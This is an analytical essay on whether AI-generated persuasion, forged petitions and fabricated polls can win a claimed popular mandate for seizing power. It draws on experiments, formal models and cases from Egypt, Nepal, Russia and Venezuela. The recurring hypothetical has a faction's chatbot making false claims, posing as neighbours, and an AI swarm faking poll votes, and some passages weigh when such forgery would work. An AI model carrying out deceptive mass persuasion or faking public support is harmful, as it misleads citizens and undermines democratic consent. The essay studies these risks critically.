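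The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link.

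Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on signing was mainly among people who already did. The reformers' chatbot may therefore be better at getting existing supporters to sign than at turning opponents into activists.

AI also raised more money than canvassers in the 2026 contest, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. All these actions were small and safe, so they are weak evidence of what people would do in front of soldiers.

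### Choosing what the majority wants

Suppose AI did make it cheap to change opinions on a national scale. Nadav Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* models how a ruling elite might use that power. The elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference may change from one period to the next. It can carry out its preferred policy only if at least half the public supports it. If support falls short, the elite can pay to shift opinion, and each additional percentage point costs more than the last.

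As an illustration, suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the elite, and shifting a fraction *x* of the public costs *kx*². An elite that cares only about the present will then pay to shift opinion by at most

*x* = √(1/*k*).

At *k* = 25, the limit is 20 points. An elite with 35% support will pay for the 15 points it lacks, but one with 25% will give up. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter (*k* = 6.25), the limit rises to 40 points. At *k* = 4 it is 50 points, enough to overcome unanimous opposition. Public opinion then no longer limits what the elite can do, although the elite must still pay to change it.

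An elite that thinks ahead may find it worthwhile to reduce support for the policy it currently wants. Suppose 70% of the public supports that policy, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy next period. At *k* = 25, moving support from 70% to 50% would cost 1, which equals the value of getting its way. If the elite cares equally about both periods, it does best to reduce support to about 63% now. It keeps its majority, and a later reversal would cost only 0.44. If support starts at 80%, the elite leaves opinion alone at this cost, but it would reduce support to 70% if persuasion cost a quarter as much.

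This is why the model predicts polarisation, by which Kunievsky means only a near-even split in opinion. A divided public is easy to tip either way, which suits a ruler who may change his mind, and cheaper persuasion lets him bring about that split faster.

In a second version of the model, two elites with opposite wishes take turns in power. An evenly divided public is easy for the next ruler to win over, so the current ruler may prefer a majority just too large for his rival to overturn, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". In the example, a semi-lock takes 70% support at *k* = 25 and 90% at *k* = 6.25. At *k* = 4, even unanimous support is barely enough, and at lower values of *k* no majority is safe. Competition can therefore make a society more united while persuasion is expensive, but opinion moves back towards an even split when persuasion becomes very cheap.

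The model gives the elite in power sole control over opinion and guarantees its rival the next turn. But the prime minister and the interior minister can both campaign at once, and the loser may never get another turn. Opinion in the model stays where the last ruler left it. In the experiments, most of the change in opinion had disappeared within a year, so a ruler would have to keep persuading people to maintain a semi-lock. He would also have less reason to divide the public in advance, because opinion might drift back before he needed the division.

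### How a false majority could come true

Fabricated support can also produce sincere support, if people like a leader partly because they think others do. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Endogenous Popularity*, tested this in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021. They told some respondents, truthfully, that about two-thirds of Russians said they supported Vladimir Putin, and called this a strong and stable majority. They gave others the same figure but added that his rating was lower than in recent years. Compared with people who saw neither description, the second group was 6 to 11 percentage points less likely to support him, while the first group's support was not significantly different.

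Respondents might only have felt freer to criticise Putin once they heard his rating was falling. To check, the researchers showed some people a list of international political figures and others the same list with Putin added, then asked how many of the figures they supported, but not which ones. The difference between the two groups' average answers gives an estimate of Putin's support without anyone having to admit opposing him. Telling people about his falling rating lowered this estimate by 12 points, so they seem to have sincerely changed their minds.

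In an article for Good Authority, the researchers suggest that much of Putin's support rests on the perception that he is popular. This somewhat overstates the experimental results, since most of his supporters stayed with him. The experiments also give much stronger evidence that looking weak can reduce a leader's support than that looking strong can increase it. The researchers think the favourable description may have told people little they didn't already believe. A less familiar leader, such as the prime minister, might gain more from a good poll. But on this evidence, a forged poll would be more useful to the interior minister, who could make the prime minister appear to be losing support.

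Support gained this way may also need constant upkeep. Suppose the prime minister has 40% support when people know the true figure, and gains three points of real support for every ten points above 40% that people believe he has. A forged poll showing 60% would raise his real support to 46%. If people then learned the real figure, his support would slip to about 42% and keep falling towards 40%. The gain could sustain itself only if each extra point people believed he had brought him at least one real point.

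### Whether induced consent authorises anyone

An officer who wants to know whether he has a duty to obey needs to ask where people's opinions came from, but he doesn't need to ask this if he only wants to know how many people would defend the prime minister.

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that we mostly find "not a genuine but a manufactured will" in politics. He compared political persuasion to advertising and thought that voters had less protection than shoppers, because a voter can rarely test a policy as clearly as a smoker can test a bad cigarette. Rather than give up on democracy, he redefined it as a system in which leaders compete for the people's votes. On his view, a prime minister can manufacture opinions and still win office legitimately, as long as his rivals are free to do the same.

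There is a good case for counting sincere support as real, whatever caused it. Everyone's politics are shaped partly by parents, teachers and newspapers they didn't choose, so if outside influence invalidated consent, hardly anyone could consent to anything. Such a rule would also be dangerous, because the interior minister could use it to dismiss any majority he disliked as brainwashed. And the experiments suggest that people change their minds in response to evidence, roughly as citizens are supposed to.

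But people also respond to false evidence. A patient hasn't properly consented to an operation if the surgeon lied about the risks, and a voter who supports a reform because of an invented statistic is in a similar position. A lie may not matter if the voter would have reached the same view without it. In the experiments, though, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. If 30% of the claims made by the prime minister's chatbot were false, he probably won some converts only because of them, and neither he nor they can easily tell which ones. He would also have deceived anyone who thought they were chatting with a neighbour.

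A campaign can also be one-sided without lying. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a coercive power does not count in its favour if that power produced the acceptance. His argument applies most clearly to a government that runs the schools and arrests its critics, and less clearly to a chatbot that people can switch off.

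Anyone who thinks sincere support is enough for a mandate also has to accept that some autocracies have a better claim to rule than their democratic neighbours. *The Puzzle of Authoritarian Legitimacy (2020)* reports surveys from 14 Asian countries in which authoritarian regimes had more public support than democratic ones. Rulers did not necessarily manufacture that support, since the essay considers economic performance, nationalism and culture as well as propaganda.

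The objection to one-sided control is stronger than the objection to influence itself, because it explains what is wrong with propaganda without invalidating everyone's opinions. An openly labelled and mostly accurate chatbot campaign that the interior minister was free to answer would give the prime minister about as good a claim to popular support as any party has after an election. The same chatbot in a country where nobody could publish a reply would win him supporters, perhaps many, but give him very little mandate. Lying added no persuasive power in the 2025 experiment, so a faction that wants a mandate has good reason to tell the truth as long as it has accurate claims that help its case.

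### Keeping the converts

The prime minister can lose the people he has persuaded. Most of the effect of one conversation fades within months, and the minister can start conversations of his own. Some people who have changed their minds once may do it again. Unlike a forged signature, which stays in place until somebody exposes it, a real supporter can leave at any time without telling him. He would therefore have to keep polling them honestly to know how much support he had, and keep campaigning to hold on to it.

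The people the prime minister persuaded may also want more than he offered. His chatbot would have given them dozens of reasons why the country needs elections, and those reasons may apply to him too. A farmer who now believes that rulers should answer to voters has no obvious reason to apply that only to the president. The farmer may want a date for the vote, an independent count and a choice of candidates. Softliners who seek support outside the ruling circle always run this risk. If the prime minister then keeps two popular rivals off the ballot, the people he persuaded will have good reasons to oppose him, including some from his own campaign.

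## When do soldiers act on a claimed mandate?

Before a commander sends troops into the capital to support the prime minister, he wants to know whether other units will join him, whether crowds will come out against him, and whether anyone will punish him later. A popular majority is useful to him if it changes one of those answers, and he may not care much how the prime minister got it.

### Whether other units will join

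Singh sees a coup as a coordination problem in which plotters do best by making their victory look settled before it is. The Ghanaian officers in his study felt obliged to side with the likely winner. Plotters' methods depend on their rank. Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, draw on Singh's work to explain why generals have the advantage over combat officers during an uprising. Combat officers command soldiers directly but depend on surprise. Generals know more about the rest of the army, the civilian elite and foreign governments, and they can talk to one another.

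In normal times, it is dangerous for a general to ask a colleague what he thinks of the president, because the colleague could report the question as evidence of treason. But a mass uprising gives the generals a reason to spend days together in a crisis room. The five commanders could then sound each other out and would depend much less on public signals.

Koehler and Albrecht looked for every mass uprising against a non-democratic government between 1945 and 2014 and found 77. They counted protests that drew more than 50,000 people or 3% of the population, cut across social groups, and lasted at least a week unless repression or a resignation ended them sooner. Officers attempted a coup in 22 of the uprisings, and all 22 succeeded, whereas only about half of coup attempts in general do.

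That suggests that when generals move against a ruler in front of a mobilised public, they have usually agreed among themselves beforehand. It doesn't mean that a large crowd guarantees success, because officers choose their moment, and in the other 55 uprisings they didn't try to remove the ruler. Koehler and Albrecht argue that the officers' motive is mostly conservative. Senior officers stand to lose positions and money if the whole regime falls, so they remove the president to save the rest of it. They may also doubt that their soldiers would obey an order to fire on the crowd, and removing the president lets them avoid giving it.

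A prime minister who brings a real crowd into the streets may get the coup he wants but be disappointed by what the commanders do next.

In *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, Johnson and Thyne compared protests with coup attempts around the world from 1951 to 2005. They argue that protests make coups more likely because they mark a regime as illegitimate, help plotters coordinate (as Casper and Tyson also found) and make foreign governments less likely to punish the new rulers. They expected the effect to be strongest when protests were non-violent or near the capital, and the data strongly supported them.

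The importance of the capital is hard to explain if officers are measuring national opinion. A march in a remote province is also evidence about the public, and perhaps better evidence if the capital is unusually hostile to the government. But a march in the capital is a stronger public signal. Comparisons of this kind can't fully separate the effect of protest from that of the crisis behind it, since a collapsing economy could cause both protests and coup plots.

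### Whether anyone will defend the ruler

A commander also has to consider the people who would protest in defense of the leader he is removing. Nikita Khrushchev's rivals removed him in 1964 before Soviet citizens heard about it. When hardliners moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, a partly free press reported the news, protests began the same evening, and the coup failed.

*Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, starts from contrasts like this one. In its model, a ruler is either good or bad, and citizens want to keep a good one and remove a bad one. An officer decides whether to depose the ruler. If the officer does, citizens decide whether to protest for the ruler's return. Protesting requires sacrifice and works only if enough of them take part.

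Let *g* be the probability that citizens give to the ruler being good, and let *K* be the chance that protesters would reverse the coup if they were certain of it. For values of *g* above one-half, the model gives

P(citizens reverse the coup) = *K*(2*g* − 1).

If citizens are no more than 50% sure that the ruler is good, nobody tries to bring him back after a coup. Suppose *K* is 60%, and the officer values a successful coup at 1, his present job at 0.7 and a failed coup at 0. If citizens are 80% sure that the ruler is good, the coup has a 36% chance of failing. It is then worth 0.64, less than his job, so he doesn't attempt it. If they are only 70% sure, the chance of failure drops to 24% and the coup is worth 0.76, so he goes ahead. At 75%, the coup and his present job are worth the same to him.

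A forged petition could make that difference without deceiving any officers. The commanders might know that the prime minister's staff faked all two million signatures, but they would still gain if the forgery convinced the president's supporters that the country had turned against him and there was little point in defending him. Fabricated support is better suited to this purpose than to most others, because the faction only needs people to stay at home.

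If the officer knows the ruler well, citizens may take a coup as a sign that the ruler was bad. Boleslavsky and colleagues find that the officer then always removes bad rulers and also "bluffs" by removing some good ones. With the same numbers, suppose 80 of 100 countries have good rulers. The officers can remove all 20 bad rulers and 60 of the good ones. Citizens who see a coup then put the chance that they have lost a good ruler at 60 out of 80, or 75%, which is just low enough for bluffing to be worthwhile. Officers without inside knowledge would not have removed any of the 100 rulers.

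In the model, a press protects a ruler when it is free enough for people to believe its favorable reports about him. Rulers may overlook that censorship weakens this protection. The model also implies that large amounts of synthetic praise could hurt the president it was meant to help, if his supporters could no longer tell whether any good news about him was true.

### Egypt, 2013

Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won Egypt's presidency in June 2012 with about 13 million votes, just under 52% of the total. In April 2013, activists launched Tamarod ("rebel"), a petition for an early presidential election. Signers gave their names and national identity numbers. By the end of June, the organisers said they had 22 million signatures, two-thirds more than Morsi's vote.

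No independent body checked the signatures Tamarod claimed to have collected against Morsi. The total was physically possible, since it required about 350,000 signatures a day for two months, which 7,000 volunteers could manage if each collected 50 a day. An auditor could have used the signers' identity numbers to contact a few hundred of them and establish within a week whether the signatures were largely genuine. But Tamarod had a strong incentive to announce a number larger than Morsi's vote count, and nobody who wanted him gone had a reason to ask for an audit.

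Tamarod's petition also called for protests on 30 June, the first anniversary of Morsi's inauguration, and enormous crowds came out in Cairo and other cities. Estimates attributed to security officials began at 14 million, and some supporters claimed more than 30 million, which would have been over a third of the population, including children. At a tightly packed four people per square metre, a square of 250 by 200 metres holds 200,000 people, so 14 million would fill 70 such squares. Because Egyptians were protesting in many places, a total in the low millions is believable, but 14 million or more is not.

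State employees had helped. Interior ministry staff later told reporters they had collected signatures, and police officers joined the protests. Army helicopters trailed national flags over the crowds. In recordings leaked in 2015, senior officers appeared to discuss money from the United Arab Emirates in an account linked to Tamarod, although Egyptian officials denied the recordings were genuine.

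The anger was real, and so were most of the people in the streets, but parts of the state had helped to organise them, and the totals were exaggerated, probably by a lot. We still don't know how many signatures were fabricated. The interior ministry's help doesn't make the signers insincere, since people can gladly sign a petition without knowing who printed it. But it matters to anyone who reads the petition as the public's message to the state, because part of the state helped to produce that message.

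On 1 July the army chief and defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, gave Morsi 48 hours to meet the people's demands. On 3 July he announced on television that Morsi was no longer president. The country's senior Muslim cleric and the Coptic pope appeared with him, and the head of the constitutional court became interim president. Koehler and Albrecht point out that Egypt's generals acted openly because they had already agreed, so they no longer needed secrecy.

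Three weeks later, Sisi asked Egyptians to fill the streets again on 26 July and give him a mandate to confront "violence and potential terrorism". Huge crowds turned out. Their support gave him an answer to anyone who later accused him of acting alone, and it made them partly responsible for what followed. He can't have learned much from them about whether he could take power, because he already had it. On 14 August, security forces cleared the Brotherhood's main protest camp in Cairo and killed hundreds of people, probably more than 800.

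Morsi's supporters had been demonstrating throughout, but Sisi didn't treat their protests as a mandate. If an army can choose which crowd to treat as a mandate, it can nearly always find one that agrees with it.

### Nepal, 2025

*Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*, a report by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, gives the popular version of events in its title. In September 2025, users of Discord, a chat platform built for video gamers, held a poll on who should run the country. Sushila Karki won, and two days later she became prime minister. If soldiers will accept a poll like that, a faction would seem to need only a few thousand convincing fake accounts.

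The poll came after the government had fallen. On 8 September police fired on young people protesting against corruption and a ban on 26 social media platforms, and 19 protesters died. The next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and the prime minister's office. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), pathologists at one Kathmandu morgue attributed 35 of the 47 deaths they examined to high-velocity gunshot wounds. Reuters (2026) reports that the uprising killed 77 people.

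The army became involved before anyone voted. *How Nepali Army stabilised situation and ushered in a new prime minister* (Pokharel, 2025) reports that the army chief, Ashok Raj Sigdel, and the heads of the other security agencies decided on the morning of 9 September not to use force and to ask Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli to resign. Oli refused at first and gave in only after repeated meetings. An army helicopter flew him out as protesters entered the grounds of his residence. Troops took over security at ten that night, and within an hour Sigdel was meeting protest leaders. *Five days, five questions* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) describes army headquarters as the country's political centre for the next few days.

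Sigdel then had to find somebody to deal with. A protester told Open Magazine's *Dissent is Digital* (2025) that about 20 groups turned up at headquarters, and that the general, shocked at how scattered they were, sent them to a hall to agree on a common agenda. One of the groups, a charity called Hami Nepal, ran the poll on its Discord server on the evening of 10 September.

*Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026) reports that the server had about 154,300 members but only 7,586 votes were cast. Karki won half of them, about 3,800 votes in a country with nearly 19 million registered voters. Nobody established who the voters were or where they lived. In Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord*, a journalist who watched the debate describes cartoon avatars with names like "Ghost" and Nepalis joining from around the world. At most 3,800 extra accounts would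 have brought another candidate level with Karki, and a single operator running an AI swarm could easily have supplied them. There is no sign that anyone tried. The organisers are known to have made only modest use of AI. Before the protests, some of them asked chatbots which memes and slogans might catch on.

Even people who took part had doubts about the process. The civic-tech activist Dridhata Silwal said the invitation link passed from person to person, which limited who could join. Kiran Garimella, who studies online communication at Rutgers University, thinks it more likely that a core of organisers had settled on a respected, neutral figure and used the server to stage a "public spectacle of ratification". *Leaderless and Logged In* (Chowdhury, 2025) reports both views. But Silwal also says that Hami Nepal's own members favoured Balendra Shah, the rapper who was then mayor of Kathmandu.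 If they did, they either changed their minds or failed to get the result they wanted, and either would make it less likely that the poll was staged from the start.

The poll didn't settle the choice. According to Pokharel's account, protest representatives talked for almost nine more hours on 11 September before they nominated Karki. Some politicians from the old parties wanted parliament to choose a young member as prime minister, with the protesters' backing. An official in the president's office said Shah's support for Karki ended that discussion. Protests outside army headquarters also eased after he spoke. Sigdel passed her name to President Ram Chandra Poudel, who consulted lawyers and party leaders before he appointed her on 12 September.

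Shah had a large following that everyone could see, and what he said seems to have influenced the talks at least as much as the poll did.

Karki was easy to accept because she was a former chief justice with a reputation for being tough on corruption, had no party, and was to govern only until an election six months later. The constitution barred her from the job, both because she was a former chief justice and because she was not in parliament. Poudel got round this with the "doctrine of necessity", the idea that an emergency can justify what the law normally forbids (Mulmi, 2025, *From Streets to Discord*). It is hard to imagine the general and the president doing the same for an unknown 25-year-old with 3,800 votes, or for one of the monarchists whom Sigdel had also invited to talks but whom the protesters refused to accept as part of their movement. If the same server had held the same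 poll in August, when Oli was in office and the police were at their posts, the army would have had no reason to pay attention to it.

Nepal voted on 5 March 2026. More than 800,000 people had newly registered, over two-thirds of them from the protesters' generation (Prakash, 2026, *Nepal’s general election will test the political power of Gen Z*). Shah's Rastriya Swatantra Party won 182 of the 275 seats, the largest majority for any party in more than six decades. Shah beat Oli by almost 50,000 votes in a constituency that Oli had won six times. Turnout was about 59%, and roughly 5.2 million people voted for Shah's party on the party-list ballot.

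Karki wasn't the winning party's candidate, so the election result doesn't show what voters thought of her. It suggests that the Discord voters, whoever they were, hadn't badly misjudged how the public felt about the old parties. A fabricated poll might have matched that mood too, since it was well known by then. But the promise of a prompt election made it much safer to accept a doubtful poll, because millions of identifiable voters could soon correct it.

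### Russia, 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin owned a private army, the Wagner Group, and a propaganda business. Wagner captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in May 2023, with very heavy loss of life. The propaganda business included the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 US presidential election. Prigozhin also had news sites and a very large following on Telegram, a messaging app, where he accused Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff of withholding ammunition from his men.

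Many Russians also genuinely admired him for his bluntness, and pollsters found him among the country's better-regarded public figures that spring. He was therefore well placed to try to win over an army with a mixture of manufactured and sincere support.

The defence ministry had ordered Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July 2023, which would have ended his independence. On 23 June he said the army had attacked his camps, and he announced a "march of justice" against the military leadership. He claimed to have 25,000 men and invited anyone who wished to join. By morning Wagner held the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column was driving towards Moscow. It shot down several military aircraft on the way. Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason on national television, and senior generals recorded appeals to the fighters to stop. That evening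 Prigozhin turned his men round in a deal brokered by the president of Belarus, and two months later he died in a plane crash.

Residents of Rostov cheered the Wagner fighters as they left. Few, if any, regular army units had joined them.

Few had tried hard to stop Wagner either. It took a major headquarters with hardly a fight and drove hundreds of kilometres in a day. This looks like what Singh's account would predict from officers who don't yet know who will win. Because Prigozhin gave up so quickly, nobody found out what they would have done if he had reached Moscow. But their waiting helped Putin, because he already held the capital and Prigozhin needed other commanders to act.

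Officers couldn't tell from Prigozhin's popularity whether anyone else would side with him. A colonel might have enjoyed his attacks on the defence minister for months, and known that his fellow officers did too, without knowing whether they would risk a treason charge for him. Much of the admiration for Prigozhin had also depended on his attacking the generals while claiming loyalty to Putin. Once Putin denounced him, his admirers had to choose between the two men, and polls taken that week found that his approval fell by about half. A troll farm can spend months making a man look popular, but it is little help on such a day. The officers had hours to decide, and the authorities were already blocking Prigozhin's news sites.

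### Evidence, coordination and permission

The three cases differ in the job that public support did for the people with guns.

| Case | Evidence of what the public would do | Coordination | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2013 | Strong from the crowds, weak from the unverified petition | The petition set a date for the protests | Clerics and a judge endorsed the takeover, and Sisi later called for a crowd to authorise force |
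| Nepal, 2025 | The uprising supplied it before the poll opened | The poll and Shah's backing helped rival protest groups settle on one name | The president appointed Karki, and voters had their say within six months |
| Russia, 2023 | Real popularity, with no sign that people would fight | Putin's speech gave officers a cue to stay loyal | None from any office or court |

A claimed mandate did not have to unite a divided army in Egypt or Nepal, because Egypt's senior officers acted together and Sigdel kept control of Nepal's army. Nepal's Discord poll gave protesters the coordination they badly needed, while the soldiers waited for a nominee. Only Prigozhin needed his public standing to make armed units switch sides, and he failed. The five commanders are much more like the Russian officers than the Egyptian or Nepali ones, which hurts the prime minister's chances.

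Prigozhin's mutiny alone can't prove that the method never works. He was attacking a president who still controlled the capital, the courts and television, whereas the president in the invented country is dying. He also never staged a public event, such as a vote or a march in Moscow, that might have given hesitant officers a common cue.

The table also shows where forgery could have worked. In both Egypt and Nepal, the weakest numbers came with facts that officers could check by looking outside. Egypt's petition total could have been wildly wrong and still served its purpose, because the crowds on 30 June supplied the evidence it lacked. Nepal's poll could be open to anyone with an internet connection, because nobody was relying on it to measure opinion.

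### Bound by a mandate or covered by it

Soldiers who say they are obeying the people may mean it, or may be giving a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. Their statements don't show which is true, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the public wants something the officers don't.

Within weeks of Morsi's removal, large crowds demanded his return, and the security forces fired on them. Tamarod's petition had asked for an early presidential election, and Sisi won one in May 2014. The generals had kept to the wording of the petition without giving anything up, so it is reasonable to conclude that they used the mandate mainly as cover. Some officers may sincerely have believed that they were saving the country at the public's request, but that belief is hard to tell from an excuse if it never required them to do anything unwelcome.

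Nepal is harder to judge. Senior officers told Pokharel that some groups had urged the army to take power and that it had declined. When a young negotiator asked Sigdel whether he was planning a coup, he replied that he wouldn't have invited the protesters if he were. The army accepted their nominee, and six months later an elected government took over. The soldiers may have felt bound by what the public wanted, or they may not have wanted to run a government that looked bankrupt, in a capital damaged by fire. It is unknown what Sigdel would have done if the nominee had threatened the army's budget or wanted officers tried for failing to protect the capital.

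Winning a genuine majority does not guarantee soldiers' support. Venezuela's commanders stayed with Nicolás Maduro after the 2024 election, despite persuasive evidence from the opposition that he had lost.

Even a justification used only as cover can later bind the officer who gave it. On 10 September Sigdel told foreign military attachés that this was no takeover and that democracy was intact. That statement would have made it harder for him to reverse his position, both abroad and among his own officers. Similarly, if a commander joins the prime minister "because the people have spoken", colleagues and soldiers may expect him to follow public opinion the next time it is expressed.

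A popular mandate protects a leader from the commanders who installed him only if he has real supporters. Suppose three commanders seize the capital for the prime minister, citing a petition he forged, and a month later decide that one of them would make a better president. If two million real people had signed the petition, the commanders would have to consider how many would protest and whether their own troops would fire on them. Because the prime minister's staff forged the signatures, the commanders can remove him as easily as they removed his predecessor, and they can justify it by publishing proof of the forgery.

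## When do foreign governments accept a claimed mandate?

Suppose the prime minister's staff send the election result, the petition and three favorable polls to the foreign patron's ambassador, and ask the patron to treat the prime minister as the country's leader. Nobody at the embassy has to obey him or fear his crowds. The patron can check his claims better than most commanders can, because it has spies, satellites and money for its own polls. But it may care less about whether the claims are true than about what it wants from the country.

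### What recognition brings

Recognition is a foreign government's decision about who may act for a state, and it can be worth a lot of money. Venezuela's state oil company owns the American refiner Citgo, and its central bank keeps gold at the Bank of England. Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* (2026) explains that control of such assets depends on whom the American and British governments recognise. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that only the president can recognise a foreign government, and Britain's highest court likewise treats its government's position as conclusive, so judges in New York or London don't decide for themselves who won power in Caracas.

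Recognition can give a faction control of money abroad even if it controls no barracks at home. It also makes loans, aid and weapons easier to get, and some of this support can pay for soldiers' loyalty.

Commanders may also treat a foreign government's support as information. Malis and Smith model a foreign leader who decides whether to visit a ruler while citizens decide whether to rebel. If the ruler survives, he gives the visitor a concession in return, such as a military base or an arms purchase. If he falls, the visitor gets no concession and looks foolish.

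Suppose the concession is worth *h*, the embarrassment costs *l*, and the ruler survives with probability *p* whether or not the visit happens. The visit is worthwhile if *ph* > (1 − *p*)*l*, which means

*p* > *l*/(*h* + *l*).

With a base worth 1 and an embarrassment of 2, the patron visits only if it thinks the prime minister has better than a two-thirds chance of surviving. If the base is worth 4, a chance above one-third is enough. In the full model, the visit can also improve the ruler's chances, which gives a patron that prefers him another reason to go.

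Rulers who receive visits from foreign leaders might survive longer for several reasons. Foreign leaders may choose to visit rulers who are already secure. Citizens may infer from a visit that a well-informed government expects the ruler to last, so fewer of them rebel. Any weapons or money that come with the visit make him harder to overthrow. If it takes 30% of the population to topple him, for example, enough aid might raise that to 50%. Each citizen also expects the others to be discouraged, which makes all these effects larger.

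Malis and Smith find that if a visiting foreign leader knows the ruler's strength very precisely, the only stable outcome is for citizens to follow the visitor's lead. The five commanders could follow the patron in the same way. They would then learn whom the patron expects to win, but nothing about whom the public wants.

The model also explains why a patron might help a ruler in secret but avoid being seen with him. The United States supported Nicaragua's Somoza regime until it fell in 1979, but top-level visits stopped after 1973.

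The forecast is weaker if the patron wants a great deal from the country, because the patron will then back a less secure leader. It is weaker still if the patron risks little by being wrong. The United States recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's parliament, as interim president in January 2019, and more than 50 governments followed. Guaidó got access to some of the state's money abroad, but Venezuela's commanders stayed with President Nicolás Maduro, and very few soldiers answered Guaidó's call to rise up that April.

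### When outsiders asked for elections

For about two decades after the Cold War, a new ruler who wanted Western money had good reason to hold an election. Goemans and Marinov found that 25% of the 167 successful coups from 1960 to 1990 led to a competitive election within five years, compared with 74% of the 43 from 1991 to 2004.

Their explanation starts with an officer who has already seized power. Staying on without an election is worth 1 to him if he succeeds and nothing if he fails. An election gives him whatever policy the typical voter would choose. If he values that policy at 0.4 and has a 60% chance of staying in power without a vote, he does better not to hold one. If foreign donors make their aid conditional on an election and his chance drops to 30%, he does better to call one. Niger's coup leader in 1999 quickly promised the European Union an election and asked for aid, which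 paid for about 80% of the state's operating budget.

Donors could rarely act fast enough to stop a coup, but they had months to put pressure on the new rulers. Goemans and Marinov found that countries more dependent on Western aid were more likely to hold elections after coups, but only after the Cold War. The timing supports their argument that donor pressure led to elections, because Western governments had strategic reasons to tolerate friendly dictators during the Cold War. But aid dependence is only an indirect measure of pressure, and other things also changed after 1990.

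An election counted as competitive if the opposition was legal, more than one party was allowed, and the top office was contested. That is a fairly low standard, and the prime minister could meet it while keeping his two most popular rivals off the ballot. In practice, many of the elections were genuine. The coup leader was out of power afterwards in about three-quarters of cases, and observers judged more than 80% of the elections they monitored to be free and fair.

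Sharan Grewal and Yasser Kureshi argue in *How to Sell a Coup* (2019) that elections are a way for coup leaders to make a seizure of power acceptable. They link the decision to hold an election partly to dependence on American military aid. An officer whose tanks need American spare parts has a practical reason to want Washington's approval.

Taku Yukawa and co-authors argue in *Coup d'état and a Democratic Signal* that protests became more useful to coup plotters after the Cold War because they let officers tell foreign governments that they were acting for the public. Casper and Tyson's explanation, that protests help elites coordinate, should also apply before 1990. The link between protests and coups appeared mainly after that, which is some evidence that foreign governments' reactions mattered.

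US law requires Washington to cut off aid after a military coup against an elected government. After Egypt's generals removed Mohamed Morsi in 2013, the Obama administration declined to decide whether a coup had taken place. Its officials knew what the army had done, so the case doesn't show that crowds deceived anyone abroad.

Oisín Tansey raises a wider objection in *The Limits of the "Democratic Coup" Thesis* (2016). Foreign pressure can produce an election without producing democracy, because a coup leader can win the election and govern as an autocrat who now claims an electoral mandate. Some foreign governments also help new autocrats stay in power. Later elections in Guinea and Gabon, which confirmed coup leaders in office, fit his argument better than they fit the figures from the 1990s.

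Some recent coup leaders have made little use of democratic language. Niger's officers blamed worsening security and bad governance when they took power in July 2023. They and the military rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso then gave themselves long terms without an election. All three governments turned from France towards Russia, which didn't make its help conditional on a vote. In terms of Goemans and Marinov's model, Russia's support raised an officer's chance of staying in power without an election. If patrons stop requiring elections, a faction has less reason to fake one for them, however easy that becomes.

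### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela, the opposition had unusually good proof of a popular mandate. The government had barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, from the presidential election of 28 July 2024, so she chose a retired ambassador, Edmundo González, to run in her place. Hours after the polls closed, the electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner. It later reported about 52% for Maduro and 43% for González, but it never published results for individual polling stations.

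Venezuela's voting machines print a tally sheet at the end of the day, and party witnesses can take copies. Machado's campaign organised volunteers across the country to collect these copies, and posted those from more than 80% of the machines online. They showed about 7.3 million votes for González and 3.3 million for Maduro. Garcia Cano (2026) writes in *Trump chose not to restore democracy in Venezuela* that González had won by two to one.

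The missing sheets couldn't have changed the winner. If the remaining machines averaged as many votes as the others, they held a little over two million, and González would still have led by nearly two million even if Maduro had won them all. The only serious way to dispute the result was to claim that the available sheets were forged. UN election experts examined a small sample of them and found the expected security features on every one.

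Anyone could look at the sheets, but governments responded differently. The United States, Argentina and several other Latin American countries said González had won. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba congratulated Maduro. The left-wing governments of Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, which were on much better terms with Caracas than Washington was, asked the electoral council for its detailed results. Brazil and Colombia never recognised either Maduro or González as the winner, and both kept their embassies open.

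Inside the country, the army stayed with Maduro. In August 2024 Machado and González publicly appealed to soldiers and police to side with the voters. The defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, responded by declaring the armed forces' absolute loyalty to the president. González left for Spain on 8 September. *Presidential elections 2024*, a page from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), lists forging public documents and computer crimes among the charges against him. Maduro began a new term in January 2025 with full control of the state, although his claim to the presidency was weaker than González's.

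### Whom Washington chose

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York for trial. Under Joe Biden, the US had called González the winner of the 2024 election, and Donald Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was still calling him the rightful president in January 2025. Trump nonetheless accepted Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as the new leader rather than González, although she had not been elected vice-president or president.

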